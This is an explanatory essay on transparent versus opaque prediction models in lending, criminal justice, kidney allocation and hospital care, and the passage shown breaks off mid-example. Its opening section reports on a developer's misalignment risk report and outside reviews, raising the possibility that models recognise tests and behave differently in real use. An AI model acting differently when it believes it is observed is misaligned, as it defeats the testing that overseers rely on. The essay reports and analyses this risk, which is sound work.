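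### When a low-risk rating depends on limited ability

Developers of the most capable AI models face a more extreme form of the same problem, because the worst outcomes they consider are catastrophes that have never happened. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) rates the risk from misalignment as low. Misalignment means that a model acts on aims its developers did not intend. The report argues in part that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that the misalignment the company knows about would do little harm, and that severe, pervasive misalignment it doesn't know about is very unlikely.

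Anthropic lists several ways this could be wrong. Hidden abilities may be stronger than it believes, and abilities or tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. Models may also recognise tests more often than the company thinks. This would undermine the rule of three, which works only if test cases are a fair sample of live ones. If a model can tell a test from real use and behaves differently in each, even a million tests without a failure would put no upper limit on its failure rate in real use.

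METR, a group that evaluates AI models, published an outside assessment in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and less on safeguards and alignment training, which is meant to give a model the aims its developers want. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Their review was fairly light and relied only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but Jurkovic and colleagues say the company redacted nothing and that they did not change their conclusions.

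As with the loan cap, an assessor who can't predict what a model would do can still ask how much damage it is able to do. But a bank sets its own loan cap, whereas a developer's models become more capable with each generation, so an argument from limited ability can stop being valid. There are signs that this argument is weakening. METR had access to extensive non-public data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the separate danger of AI speeding up AI research. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

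The argument is also of little use to a loan applicant. A model needs no remarkable abilities to refuse thousands of people wrongly.

### What caution costs

Critics of this kind of worst-case reasoning reply that precaution against unknown behaviour also has drawbacks. A bank that refuses to use an opaque model may make less accurate or slower decisions. NIST warns that trying to eliminate risk entirely can be counterproductive, because some failures are unavoidable and the effort takes resources away from more serious problems. It also calls for a human baseline, since the loan officers a model would replace make severe errors too. The OCC lists faster service, better fraud detection and wider access to financial services among the possible benefits of AI in banking, but doesn't quantify them.

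In the earlier illustration, caution saves money if it prevents enough severe errors. Suppose the transparent model makes 300 more ordinary mistakes per 100,000 decisions than the opaque one, at a cost of 10 each, or 3,000 in total. In return, the bank avoids any severe errors the opaque model would have made on the 1,800 out-of-scope applicants whom the reviewer could clear by reading the transparent model. Each severe error costs 100, so the bank breaks even if it avoids 30 of them, or one for every 60 of those applicants. If the opaque model would make severe errors more often than that, the transparent model is cheaper on average. If the opaque model would make them as rarely as it does for salaried employees, at most one in 1,000, the bank would spend 3,000 to avoid a loss of less than 200.

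The critics are right that a ceiling of 2,100 errors is not, by itself, a reason to reject a model. The bank needs some evidence about the true rate, which opacity makes harder to get. Someone who cares especially about the worst outcomes could reasonably accept a higher average loss to avoid them. It also matters who bears the loss, because the 300 ordinary mistakes would be spread over all applicants, while the severe ones would fall on a small group with unusual lives. All of this assumes that the transparent model makes more mistakes on ordinary cases, and if it doesn't, the choice is much easier.

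## Does a transparent model have to be less accurate?

The bank's calculation assumed that the transparent model would make 300 more ordinary mistakes per 100,000 decisions than the opaque one. Many people in machine learning expect transparent models to be less accurate. Rudin calls this a myth for data that come as a table of meaningful facts, such as income, age and missed payments. The evidence mostly supports Rudin for lending and criminal justice, but in some other areas transparent models are less accurate.

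### The case against explaining black boxes

Rudin objects to the common practice of building an opaque model and then fitting a second, simpler model to explain it. The second model can't match the first in every case, because if it did, people could use it on its own and discard the first. If the two agree on 90% of cases, one explanation in ten is wrong, and someone who receives an explanation can't tell whether theirs is wrong.

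Two models can also give the same outputs for different reasons. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race mattered in the linear model, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS appears to be nonlinear and may not depend on race except through race's correlation with age and criminal history.

Opaque scores are also awkward to use. COMPAS doesn't account for how serious the current charge is, so a judge has to weigh that separately, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. Clerks also have to type in about 130 answers, and if each answer has an independent 1% chance of being mistyped, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error.

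Rudin argues that on tabular data, black-box models are often not significantly more accurate than transparent ones. A chart from DARPA, the US defence research agency, shows accuracy falling as models become easier to explain, but the chart isn't based on data and its axes have no numbers. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The larger improvements came from reading the models to find problems in the data, then correcting them.

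### Why a simple model often exists

Rudin's explanation starts from underspecification, which makes a model's behaviour harder to anticipate but also gives developers a choice of models. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, examined how large that choice is. A model $f$ belongs to the Rashomon set if $L(f) \le L(f^*) + \varepsilon$, where $L$ is average error, $f^*$ is the best model and $\varepsilon$ is the extra error allowed. The statistician Leo Breiman took the name from a film in which four people give different accounts of the same crime.

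Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, explain why a large Rashomon set tends to contain a simple model. Suppose that every complicated model has a simple one within a distance $\delta$, where distance measures how much their predictions differ. A ball of radius $\delta$ around any complicated model then contains a simple model. If the whole ball fits inside the Rashomon set, that simple model is in the set too, so it is nearly as accurate as the best model. A set with room for many separate balls contains at least that many simple models. A small set may not have room for even one ball, and the nearest simple model could then fall outside the set.

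Measuring the whole set is difficult, but it is easy to check whether several very different methods score about the same on a dataset. If they do, the set is probably large, and Semenova and colleagues suggest that searching for an accurate simple model is likely to be worthwhile.

Transparent models did about as well as black-box models on data that FICO, the US credit scoring company, released for a competition to explain black-box models. In the comparison by Rudin and colleagues, a transparent two-layer additive model had an AUC of 0.806, compared with 0.792 for an eight-layer neural network and 0.789 for boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees. These differences are smaller than the variation between test runs. A single decision tree with seven end points was right about 72% of the time, the same as the boosted trees. The organisers had not expected any transparent model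 to do so well. However, the data seem to cover an unusually risky group of borrowers whose defaults are hard to predict, so the models might differ more on a bank's ordinary customers.

### Why noise helps

Noise is the part of an outcome that the inputs don't determine. For example, two borrowers may have identical records, but one loses a job and defaults. The effect is easiest to see if each recorded outcome is flipped at random with probability $\rho$, which is less than one half. A model's error rate then becomes

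$$L_\rho(f) = \rho + (1-2\rho)\,L(f)$$

and the gap between any two models shrinks by a factor of $1-2\rho$. Suppose two models have error rates of 10% and 14% without noise. If a quarter of the outcomes flip, the rates become 30% and 32%. With a margin $\varepsilon$ of two percentage points, the second model was outside the Rashomon set before and is now inside it.

*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes another route to simple models that perform well, which depends on the analyst's choices. Noise makes it easier for a complicated model to fit accidents in the training data, so it does worse on new cases. An analyst who notices this will switch to a simpler class of models, such as decision trees with fewer levels. A larger share of the models in that class will perform almost as well as the best one, so an even simpler model is more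 likely to do well too.

The researchers found that simpler model classes had a larger share of good models on 19 datasets. When they added noise to 12 datasets, the number of good small decision trees rose on average. They proved some steps of their argument under particular assumptions, but acknowledge that the evidence linking noise to a larger set of good models (the Rashomon set) is mostly experimental.

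Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, states that the argument requires outcomes that are noisy enough and simple models that can closely imitate the complicated ones. The second condition depends on what counts as simple. Rudin counts a model as simple if it fits on an index card or a sheet of paper, which allows for additive models and carefully optimised trees. A linear model has to change its estimate of a person's risk by the same amount for every year of age, and Rudin knows of no criminal justice or healthcare model for which that is appropriate. An additive model can let the estimated risk fall with age and then level off.

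Breiman thought accuracy usually required complexity. Rudin replies that Breiman was judging simple models by linear ones and by trees from CART, a 1984 program that doesn't search for the best possible tree. Current programs can find accurate small trees in seconds or minutes.

### Three rules against COMPAS

Rudin's best-known example compares COMPAS with a model of three rules, which Rudin reports is equally accurate. The model predicts that a person will be arrested within two years if any of these is true:

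- The person is male and aged 18 to 20.
- The person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences.
- The person has more than three prior offences.

For everyone else it predicts no arrest. A program called CORELS found these rules by minimising the share of wrong predictions plus a penalty $\lambda$ for each rule. If $\lambda$ is 0.01, the program adds a rule only if the rule lowers the error rate by at least one percentage point. On records from Broward County, Florida, the rules and COMPAS had similar rates of false alarms and missed arrests.

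The comparison favors CORELS because it learned its rules from Florida data, while COMPAS was designed by experts from surveys and is used in courts across the country. Two models can also be equally accurate because both predict poorly. COMPAS is not a machine learning model and may not be complicated, so matching it doesn't show that three rules could match a good neural network. Rudin does cite other studies in which standard and transparent machine learning methods predicted reoffending about equally well.

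The rules also predict an arrest for every 19-year-old man, whatever his record, but not for a 19-year-old woman with three prior offences. Many courts would find that unacceptable, but a defendant's lawyer can at least see the rule and object to it. Despite these weaknesses, the example undermines the claim that courts need a secret tool with more than 130 inputs to predict this accurately.

### Where transparency has a cost

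On other data, simple models do worse. *XNNTAB* (Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2025) tested two transparent methods and XGBoost, a widely used program for building boosted trees, on seven public datasets. The measure was macro F1, which reflects both false alarms and missed cases and gives every category equal weight. A score of 1 is perfect.

| Dataset | Logistic regression | Decision tree | XGBoost | XGBoost's lead over the better simple model |
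|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit risk | 0.701 | 0.645 | 0.716 | 0.015 |
| Customers leaving | 0.601 | 0.735 | 0.750 | 0.015 |
| Income | 0.782 | 0.787 | 0.815 | 0.028 |
| Spam | 0.921 | 0.915 | 0.957 | 0.036 |
| Car ratings | 0.358 | 0.932 | 0.974 | 0.042 |
| Forest cover | 0.476 | 0.844 | 0.942 | 0.098 |
| Gestures | 0.224 | 0.448 | 0.638 | 0.190 |

The pattern roughly fits Rudin's theory. The gap is smallest for credit risk and customers leaving, which depend on unpredictable events in people's lives, and much larger for forest cover, which XGBoost predicts well. The gesture data fit less well, because even XGBoost often misclassifies the gestures.

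Elhadri and colleagues did not test additive models, which can be much more accurate than linear ones and probably close part of the gap. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (Selbæk and Hammer, 2026) reports an average AUC, on a different group of datasets, of 0.917 for opaque models, 0.900 for an additive model and 0.883 for a linear one.

Elhadri and colleagues' own model, XNNTab, comes closer to XGBoost than the simple models do on six of the seven datasets. It scores 0.634 on gestures and 0.700 on credit risk, the latter about the same as logistic regression. XNNTab is a neural network that adds up learned features, and a separate program describes each feature with a short rule. A person could not follow it as easily as a scorecard, although Elhadri and colleagues call it fully interpretable. A single credit decision uses 19 features on average and a forest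 cover decision uses 115, and the program can't find a rule for every feature.

Since the gap varies so much, a bank can find out how much accuracy it would lose with a transparent model only by building both kinds. Rudin suggests two rules that would make this comparison an obligation. The stronger rule would prohibit an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate transparent one exists. The weaker one would require organisations that introduce opaque models to report how accurate transparent methods are on the same task. The weaker rule seems easier to enforce, because a regulator wouldn't have to decide what counts as equal accuracy. Either rule would mean extra work. Rudin acknowledges that good transparent models take more computation and expertise to build, and that many organisations lack the staff.

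### Which kidneys are hard to place?

A study of kidney transplants shows where accuracy can be lost. US transplant organisations offer each donated kidney to patients in a set order. Nearly 30% of recovered kidneys go unused, partly because they deteriorate while the organisations look for someone to accept them. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (Pollack, Daillak and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built to predict which kidneys nobody would accept within the first 100 offers, so that the organisations could consider offering those out of order.

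The system uses a decision tree and a set of 80 rules taken from a larger collection of trees. For each kidney, each model gives a 99% confidence interval for the chance of early acceptance. A model recommends an action only if its whole interval is above or below two thirds. If only one model makes a recommendation, the system follows it. If neither does, or they contradict each other, the system defers the case to a person or a more complex model. In the tests, XGBoost handled the deferred cases.

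| Recommendation from the transparent models | Share of 21,574 test kidneys | Accuracy of transparent models | Accuracy of XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models agree | 79.4% | 84.9% | 85.3% |
| Decision tree only | 7.8% | 56.5% | 65.8% |
| Rule set only | 6.4% | 60.6% | 65.3% |
| None, or a contradiction (deferred) | 6.5% | – | 70.4% |

Overall, the system was correct for about 80.2% of kidneys and XGBoost for about 81.5%. Most of the difference comes from kidneys for which only one transparent model made a recommendation, and the system does not defer these. If it deferred them, its overall accuracy would rise to about 81.2%, but people or XGBoost would have to handle about a fifth of all kidneys instead of 6.5%.

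The remaining difference could matter to patients. Among 2,738 unused kidneys outside the lowest quality range, the system flagged 1,920 as hard to place and XGBoost flagged 2,079. Some of the extra 159 kidneys might have reached a patient, although a flag doesn't guarantee a transplant.

However, these accuracy figures measure agreement with past decisions, which may have been wrong. Pollack and colleagues had an AI agent compare 113 of the system's rules with medical research, and the agent suggested reconsidering eight. Six concerned kidneys with acute injury, which recent studies suggest need not do worse after a transplant. A model would score well for copying doctors' past reluctance to accept these kidneys. The review was exploratory, and doctors would need to check the agent's suggestions.

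### Who gets the transparent part?

The kidney system, as tested, is a hybrid model, which sends some cases to a transparent part and the rest to an opaque one. *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed* (Jabbar Zare, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2026) describes a hybrid model that predicts reoffending. It has rules for people aged 30 or over with three or fewer prior crimes, and for people aged 24 to 30 with more than five. Everyone else goes to a random forest, an opaque model made of many decision trees. No rule covers anyone under 24, so a lawyer for a 20-year-old defendant can never read how the model reached its prediction.

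The researchers measured this kind of inequality as the largest difference between any two groups in the share of people the transparent part handles. If it handled 80% of women and 30% of men, the difference would be 0.5. They used four methods to train thousands of models on data about reoffending, income and employment. In several cases the difference approached 1, so nearly everyone in one group got a transparent decision and nearly everyone in another got an opaque one. On the reoffending data, one method generally gave African-American defendants fewer transparent decisions than other groups. The differences were usually largest when both parts handled a substantial share of cases, which is also when a hybrid model is most useful.

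Developers can reduce this problem by limiting the difference during training. When Jabbar Zare and colleagues limited it to 0.05, it fell sharply on new cases as well, and accuracy hardly changed. But the limit did not make individual assignments less arbitrary. Two equally accurate hybrids could still send the same person to different parts, so whether someone gets a readable decision may depend on which hybrid the developer happened to choose.

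### Text and images

For free text and images, developers generally have no simple model that performs as well as a large neural network. Rudin attributes this to a lack of noise. Whether a photograph contains a chair does not depend on chance, so models can improve until they are almost always right, and few simple models will come close to the best.

The inputs must be part of the explanation as well as noise, because a model may use a doctor's notes to predict something as uncertain as whether a patient will return to hospital. Rudin's original argument was about data with meaningful features, and a single pixel or word means little by itself. A bank could have a language model extract facts from an applicant's letter and enter them in a scorecard. People could then read the scoring and check the facts against the letter, but they couldn't see how the language model had chosen those facts.

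Rudin hopes that image models can become partly transparent. One design identifies a bird by comparing parts of the photograph, such as the head and throat, with examples from its training data and adding up the similarities. It is about as accurate as the opaque networks it was adapted from. A user can see which examples the model used and how much each contributed, but a neural network still calculates the similarities, so the design is much less transparent than a scorecard.

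### When conditions change

Most of these comparisons test models on cases similar to their training data, and the ranking may not hold on different cases. *Epistemic Compression* (Lukas, 2026) compared simple and complex models as conditions changed over time. On US consumer loans from 2011 to 2016, the AUC of a complex neural network fell by 0.039, while that of a logistic regression with eight inputs rose by 0.020. The gap between the two models shifted by about 0.06, which is larger than any difference between models in the FICO comparison.

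Lukas also predicted deaths in intensive care. A neural network's AUC fell from 0.954 on its training data to 0.760 on later patients, while a logistic regression's rose from 0.733 to 0.739. A hospital relying on the training figures would have expected the neural network to lead by 0.221, but it led by only 0.021 on later patients. Lukas judges the logistic regression better because it was more stable. But the neural network still scored higher on later patients, so it seems the better choice for a hospital that wants the best predictions. Part of its drop was probably overfitting, which a held-out test from the same period would have revealed.

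Lukas's review of published results found that simple models did better than complex ones in eight of ten fields with changing conditions. The review is exploratory, and Lukas chose the fields. Simplicity doesn't guarantee stability, as the linear models of eye pressure showed. A bank can get better evidence by leaving its most recent loans out of the training data and testing both kinds of model on them, although loans from good years can't show how either model would perform in a recession.

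## How much assessment work does a transparent model save?

Suppose a lender's model uses fifteen facts about each applicant and sorts each fact into four levels, such as four bands of income. There are then $4^{15}$, or about 1.07 billion, possible applicants. If the model is opaque, it could treat any one of them unexpectedly, and a reviewer would have to run that case to find out. If it is an additive model without interactions, it assigns a number to each level of each fact and adds up the fifteen numbers that apply. A reviewer who reads all 60 numbers can work out the score of any possible applicant.

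The reviewer can also answer questions about whole groups of applicants. Suppose a recent bankruptcy subtracts 60 points, the other fourteen inputs can add at most 90, and the lender requires 40. Then nobody with a recent bankruptcy can get a loan, because their highest possible total is 30. The reviewer can establish this without testing each of the 268 million combinations of the other inputs.

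This comparison somewhat overstates the work of assessing the opaque model. At a million cases a second, a computer could run all 1.07 billion combinations through a small neural network in about 18 minutes. But somebody would still have to judge whether the outputs made sense, and the number of combinations soon becomes too large to run. With 46 inputs at four levels each, there are about $5 \times 10^{27}$.

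Interactions between inputs reduce the saving. In a purely additive model, a recent house move lowers everyone's score by the same number of points. If the deduction depends on age, the reviewer has to read a table of sixteen numbers for that pair of inputs.

| Terms in the model | Numbers to read |
|---|---|
| 15 single inputs | 60 |
| The same, plus 10 pairs | 220 |
| The same, plus all 105 pairs | 1,740 |
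| The same, plus all 455 groups of three | 30,860 |
| One term that combines all 15 inputs | about 1.07 billion |

Additive models stay readable only if they have few interactions between features. Explainable boosting machines, a modern type of additive model, automatically find useful pairwise interactions. They can also include interactions among three or more features, but Liyanage and Thayasivam (2025) note in *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* that the standard plots of the whole model leave these out. A reviewer should check whether a model has any of these larger interactions before relying on the plots.

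People can work out what a transparent model will do by reading its numbers, but they still have to test whether its outputs are right. Amsterdam could read its welfare model and still needed a trial to see how it performed.

### The pneumonia model

In the mid-1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a linear method. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains why the researchers still decided against using the neural networks on patients.

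Another program, which learned readable rules from the same kind of data, had produced the rule that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. The pattern in the records was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. But a hospital that used this prediction to decide whom to admit would have sent people with asthma home without the care that had lowered their death rate.

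The researchers knew several ways to fix the asthma problem in a neural network, such as removing asthma from the inputs. They worried more about similar patterns they hadn't found. If pregnant women had also received especially aggressive treatment, for example, the network might have learned to send them home too. Logistic regression had made the same mistake about asthma, but the researchers could see and change the weight, so they chose that model despite its lower accuracy.

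Caruana and colleagues later reused one of the datasets, which covered 14,199 patients, to fit an additive model. The model had a curve for each of 46 inputs, plus terms for ten of the 1,035 possible pairs of inputs. Its AUC was 0.858, slightly better than that of boosted trees (0.849) and logistic regression (0.843), so the readable model was no less accurate on these data.

The model adds up the values from its curves to get a total $s$, and converts this to a probability of death:

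$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

A total of −2.2 corresponds to a risk of about 10%, roughly the average for these patients. If a patient's terms other than asthma add up to −1.7, their predicted risk is about 15%. If the asthma term then subtracts 0.5, the prediction falls to about 10%, and a doctor can see which term lowered it.

The new model clearly showed the asthma pattern and two others that the earlier project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk. Caruana and colleagues suspect the same cause, since these patients may get care sooner or receive more of it. An odd shape in the heart rate curve led them to discover that the data contained no rates between 40 and 120. Staff had apparently treated all rates in that range as normal and entered them as zero.

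An expert can repair the asthma term by setting it to zero or by redrawing it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. Each term averages zero over the training patients, so removing one doesn't shift the average prediction. Editing the term is probably safer than deleting asthma from the data and retraining, because a retrained model could pick up the same pattern through related inputs, such as wheezing. Redrawing the term takes medical judgment, though, because the records contain little evidence about what happens to people with asthma who don't get intensive care.

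A reviewer can't tell whether the asthma curve needs repair without knowing how the model will be used. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, says that the original model is right for a health insurer, which wants to know how patients fare under the care they actually receive. The same model is dangerous when used to decide who gets that care.

The neural network of the 1990s had probably learned the other patterns too. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a conference abstract, the researchers now believe it treated both chest pain and heart disease as signs of low risk. They didn't know this at the time because the rule-learning program had no rules about either. If they had corrected the network only for asthma before putting it into use, those errors would have remained.

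They could have found some of them without a transparent model. A reviewer can change one input at a time in an opaque model, average the effect over many patients, and plot the results as a curve. Selbæk and Hammer found that predictions built from such curves were nearly as accurate as the opaque models on the datasets they tested. They also proved that these curves are the best possible additive summary of a model when its inputs are independent. Medical inputs are rarely independent. The curves also don't show what the opaque model does with unusual combinations of inputs, whereas the additive model's curves and pairwise terms describe it completely.

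### How many questions does an auditor need?

Sometimes a model is simple but secret, and an auditor can only submit cases and look at the decisions. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) works out how many cases an auditor needs to find out whether a particular input, such as sex, ever changes the decision.

Without explanations, the auditor can still test whether that input affects any model's decisions by submitting random pairs of applicants who differ only in that input. By the rule of three, if the input changes the decision for one pair in 1,000, the auditor needs about 3,000 pairs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one such change.

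An auditor who knows that the model is a linear classifier, which approves an applicant when a weighted sum of inputs is high enough, may need only one case. The owner has to return a counterfactual explanation with the decision, meaning the most similar applicant who would have received the opposite decision. Suppose the secret weights are 3 for income, 4 for savings and 0 for time at the current address, and the total must reach 15. An applicant with values of 2, 1 and 5 has a total of 10, so the model refuses them. The nearest applicant it would approve has values of 2.6, 1.8 and 5. The changes of 0.6 and 0.8 are in the same proportion as the weights for income and savings, and time at the address hasn't changed. Because the model is linear, this proves that time at the address has a weight of zero and can't affect anybody's decision.

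The same answer from a neural network would show only that time at the address didn't help this applicant reach the nearest approval. The input could still matter for someone else. The auditor saves so many queries because the transparent model's form guarantees that what holds for one applicant holds for all of them.

Other explanations help less. An anchor is a region around a case in which the model's decision stays the same. In the worst case anchors give the auditor no useful extra information, but in an experiment on income data, typical anchors cut the number of queries by more than half. For a decision tree, the natural explanation is the path of checks that led to the decision. In the worst case, the auditor may need about as many queries as the tree has nodes, but the averages were much lower:

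| Decision tree | Nodes | Queries with paths shown | Queries with random testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, 9 levels deep | 188 | 11 | 248 |
| Credit default, 15 levels | 1,030 | 54 | 905 |
| Forest cover, 15 levels | 4,196 | 2 | 9 |

All these results assume that the owner answers truthfully. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that the auditor can't detect an owner who answers every question using a different model.

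*Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) examines a less blatant kind of cheating, in which the owner replaces the model after the audit with one that gives the same answers on every case the auditor checked. The auditor wants to estimate the difference in approval rates between two groups. The paper proves that if the owner's type of model is flexible enough to fit any pattern of decisions, no method of choosing cases works better than random sampling, because one applicant's result reveals nothing about anyone else's. This is a worst case, since real neural networks usually treat similar people similarly. But the result suggests that limiting lenders to simple types of model would make audits harder to cheat.

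### Which questions are hard for a computer?

Even someone with a full copy of a model may find it hard to answer questions about it. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) compared models whose inputs and outputs are all yes or no in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*. In the table below, "easy" means a program can always answer in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. "Hard" means no program can do this for every model, assuming $P \neq NP$, which most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved.

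| Question | Decision tree | Linear model | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change that would reverse this decision? | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| Do these facts settle the decision, whatever the others are? | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| What is the smallest set of facts that settles it? | Hard | Easy | Harder still |
| How many possible applicants with these facts would it approve? | Easy | Hard | Hard |

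To answer the first question for a linear model, a program ranks the inputs by how much each could move the total towards the opposite decision, and changes them in that order until the decision flips. This doesn't work for a neural network, because the effect of changing one input depends on the others.

The last question may matter most to a reviewer who cares about downside risk, because its answer covers cases that nobody has tested. It is hard to answer for linear models in general, but becomes manageable when the weights are small whole numbers, as on a scorecard. Restricting the weights this way doesn't help with neural networks.

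*Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) extended this work to additive models. If each input has only a few possible values, as in the lender's model with four levels, the first three questions in the table are easy to answer. If the inputs can take any value and each curve comes from a neural network or boosted trees, finding the smallest change that reverses a decision is hard again. Bassan and colleagues suggest sorting inputs into bands and rounding the weights, as scorecards already do.

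When the inputs of an additive model can take only a few fixed values, it can be hard to tell whether a particular input ever affects a decision. For example, one input might be worth one point while all the others are worth multiples of ten and the threshold is 35. That input changes the score but never the decision, and confirming this requires knowing which totals the other inputs can produce. When the curves are smooth and the inputs can take any value, it is easy to tell, because an input is irrelevant only if its curve is zero everywhere.

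These results describe worst cases, so a particular neural network may be easier to analyse, and specialised solvers can sometimes answer hard questions about real models. Barceló and colleagues also don't claim that their measure is the right definition of interpretability, since it measures a computer's work, not a person's understanding.

### Measured savings from seeing more of the output

There seem to be few direct measurements of how much audit work a transparent model saves. In a related study, *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026) audited neural networks that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. They tested whether the share of positive predictions differed between men and women by more than five percentage points. The auditor checked randomly chosen people one at a time and stopped when the evidence was strong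 enough or after 4,000 people.

In some audits, the auditor saw only the yes-or-no decision. In others, they saw the probability behind it or the logit, the network's raw score before it becomes a probability.

| Data | True gap | Decisions only | Probabilities | Logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California census survey | 9.2 points | 2,349 | 2,157 | 708 |
| Older income dataset | 17.2 points | 191 | 94 | 77 |

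The table gives the average number of people checked over 20 runs. Using logits cut this number by about two thirds on the harder data and by slightly less on the easier data, where the gap was so large that audits found it quickly even from decisions alone. Individual runs varied widely. With decisions only, a quarter of the audits on the California data were still inconclusive when they ended.

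The model was an equally opaque neural network in all three columns, so this is evidence about an auditor's level of access, not about transparency. The audits with richer outputs also measured a proxy, comparing men's and women's average probabilities or logits using separate thresholds. These averages can differ even if both groups receive positive decisions equally often. Richer outputs also saved work less reliably in a different fairness test, which looked only at people who actually earned more than $50,000. On the California data, that test used an average of 2,711 people with decisions only, 1,060 with probabilities and 3,329 with logits, and the logit audits usually ended without a conclusion. On the older dataset, audits often ended without a conclusion whichever outputs the auditor saw.

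An auditor with a published scorecard and the same people's records could score everybody and calculate the gap without querying the owner. But the auditor could do the same with a neural network if the owner handed over a copy, so access matters more than readability for this question.

### People who see the model can miss its mistakes

A transparent model saves work only if people use what they can see. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. Some participants saw the model's weights and others saw only its predictions. The model used either two inputs or eight, but both versions gave the same predictions for nearly all the apartments.

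People who saw the weights of the two-input model were best at guessing what it would predict, so transparency made the model more predictable. But it didn't make them follow the model more closely on ordinary apartments, where they would have done better by simply accepting its prediction.

The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, whatever the number of bedrooms, so its estimate was much too high. In the first two experiments, people who saw the weights corrected this mistake less than people who didn't. In the third, participants wrote down their own estimates before seeing the model's, and the difference disappeared. The difference returned in the fourth experiment, except among participants who got a warning that the apartment was unusual.

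Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the extra numbers distracted people from the odd apartment. They suggest warning users about unusual cases and hiding the weights until someone asks for them. The participants were members of the public using one model for one task, so a trained loan officer might do better. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) tested a different task, predicting demand for bikes, and found no significant difference in accuracy between people who saw a transparent model and those who saw a black box.

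These results are discouraging for a bank that expects its staff to catch a transparent model's errors one application at a time. They are less informative about a reviewer who examines the model before anyone uses it. The researchers themselves designed the unusual apartments by reading the model's weights and noticing that it overvalued bathrooms. They write that this kind of analysis would have been harder with a black box.

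### Too many curves to read

Caruana and colleagues also built an additive model that predicts which patients will return to hospital within 30 days. It has 3,956 inputs and 4,456 terms. At one minute per term, a reviewer would need more than 74 hours to check it, compared with about an hour for the pneumonia model. It was about as accurate as boosted trees, and they describe it as surprisingly intelligible because usually fewer than 100 terms matter for any one patient.

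That argument works well for a doctor who wants to understand one patient's prediction, but less well for a reviewer looking for rare, dangerous patterns. Many of the terms also overlap. One patient's risk was high partly because of four counts of inpatient visits, covering their whole history, the past year, six months and three months. A recent stay raises all four counts, so no single curve shows its full effect.

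Caruana and colleagues recommend sorting the terms by importance when there are too many to read. If a reviewer sorts by how much each term improves overall accuracy, a term that is badly wrong for a few hundred patients may appear near the bottom of the list. Sorting by another measure they suggest, the largest effect a term can have on any patient, would put it much nearer the top.

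## Can explanations produced afterwards make up for opacity?

Many organisations keep an opaque model and explain its outputs afterwards. For models that score tables of data, such as loan applications, three common methods are LIME, Shapley values and counterfactual explanations. These can help people find errors, especially ones they already suspect. They are much less useful for predicting how a model will score people unlike those in its data.

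### Three ways to explain a refusal

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, shows how a model's output changes for cases similar to a given one. It makes many slightly altered versions of, for example, a loan application, runs the opaque model on each, and fits a linear formula to the results, giving more weight to the versions closest to the original. The formula might show that, for people much like this applicant, each extra €1,000 of income lowers the predicted risk of default by half a percentage point. It doesn't show what happens for less similar applicants, whose predicted risk might stop falling or even rise as income increases. It can also miss a sudden jump among similar applicants, because the formula is linear.

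Shapley values divide up the difference between one applicant's prediction and the average prediction, giving each input a share. Let $v(S)$ be the model's average prediction when the inputs in the set $S$ have this applicant's values and the others vary as they do in a comparison group. If $N$ is the set of all $p$ inputs, the share of input $j$ is

$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(p-|S|-1)!}{p!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{j\}) - v(S)\big]$$

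The Shapley value of input $j$ is the average change in the prediction when that input is fixed, taken over every possible order of fixing the inputs one at a time. SHAP is the usual software method for calculating or estimating Shapley values.

Suppose two invented models predict default from only two facts, and the four kinds of applicant are equally common.

| Applicant | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
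| Neither | 8% | 2% |
| Recent house move only | 12% | 15% |
| Low income only | 18% | 21% |
| Both | 30% | 30% |

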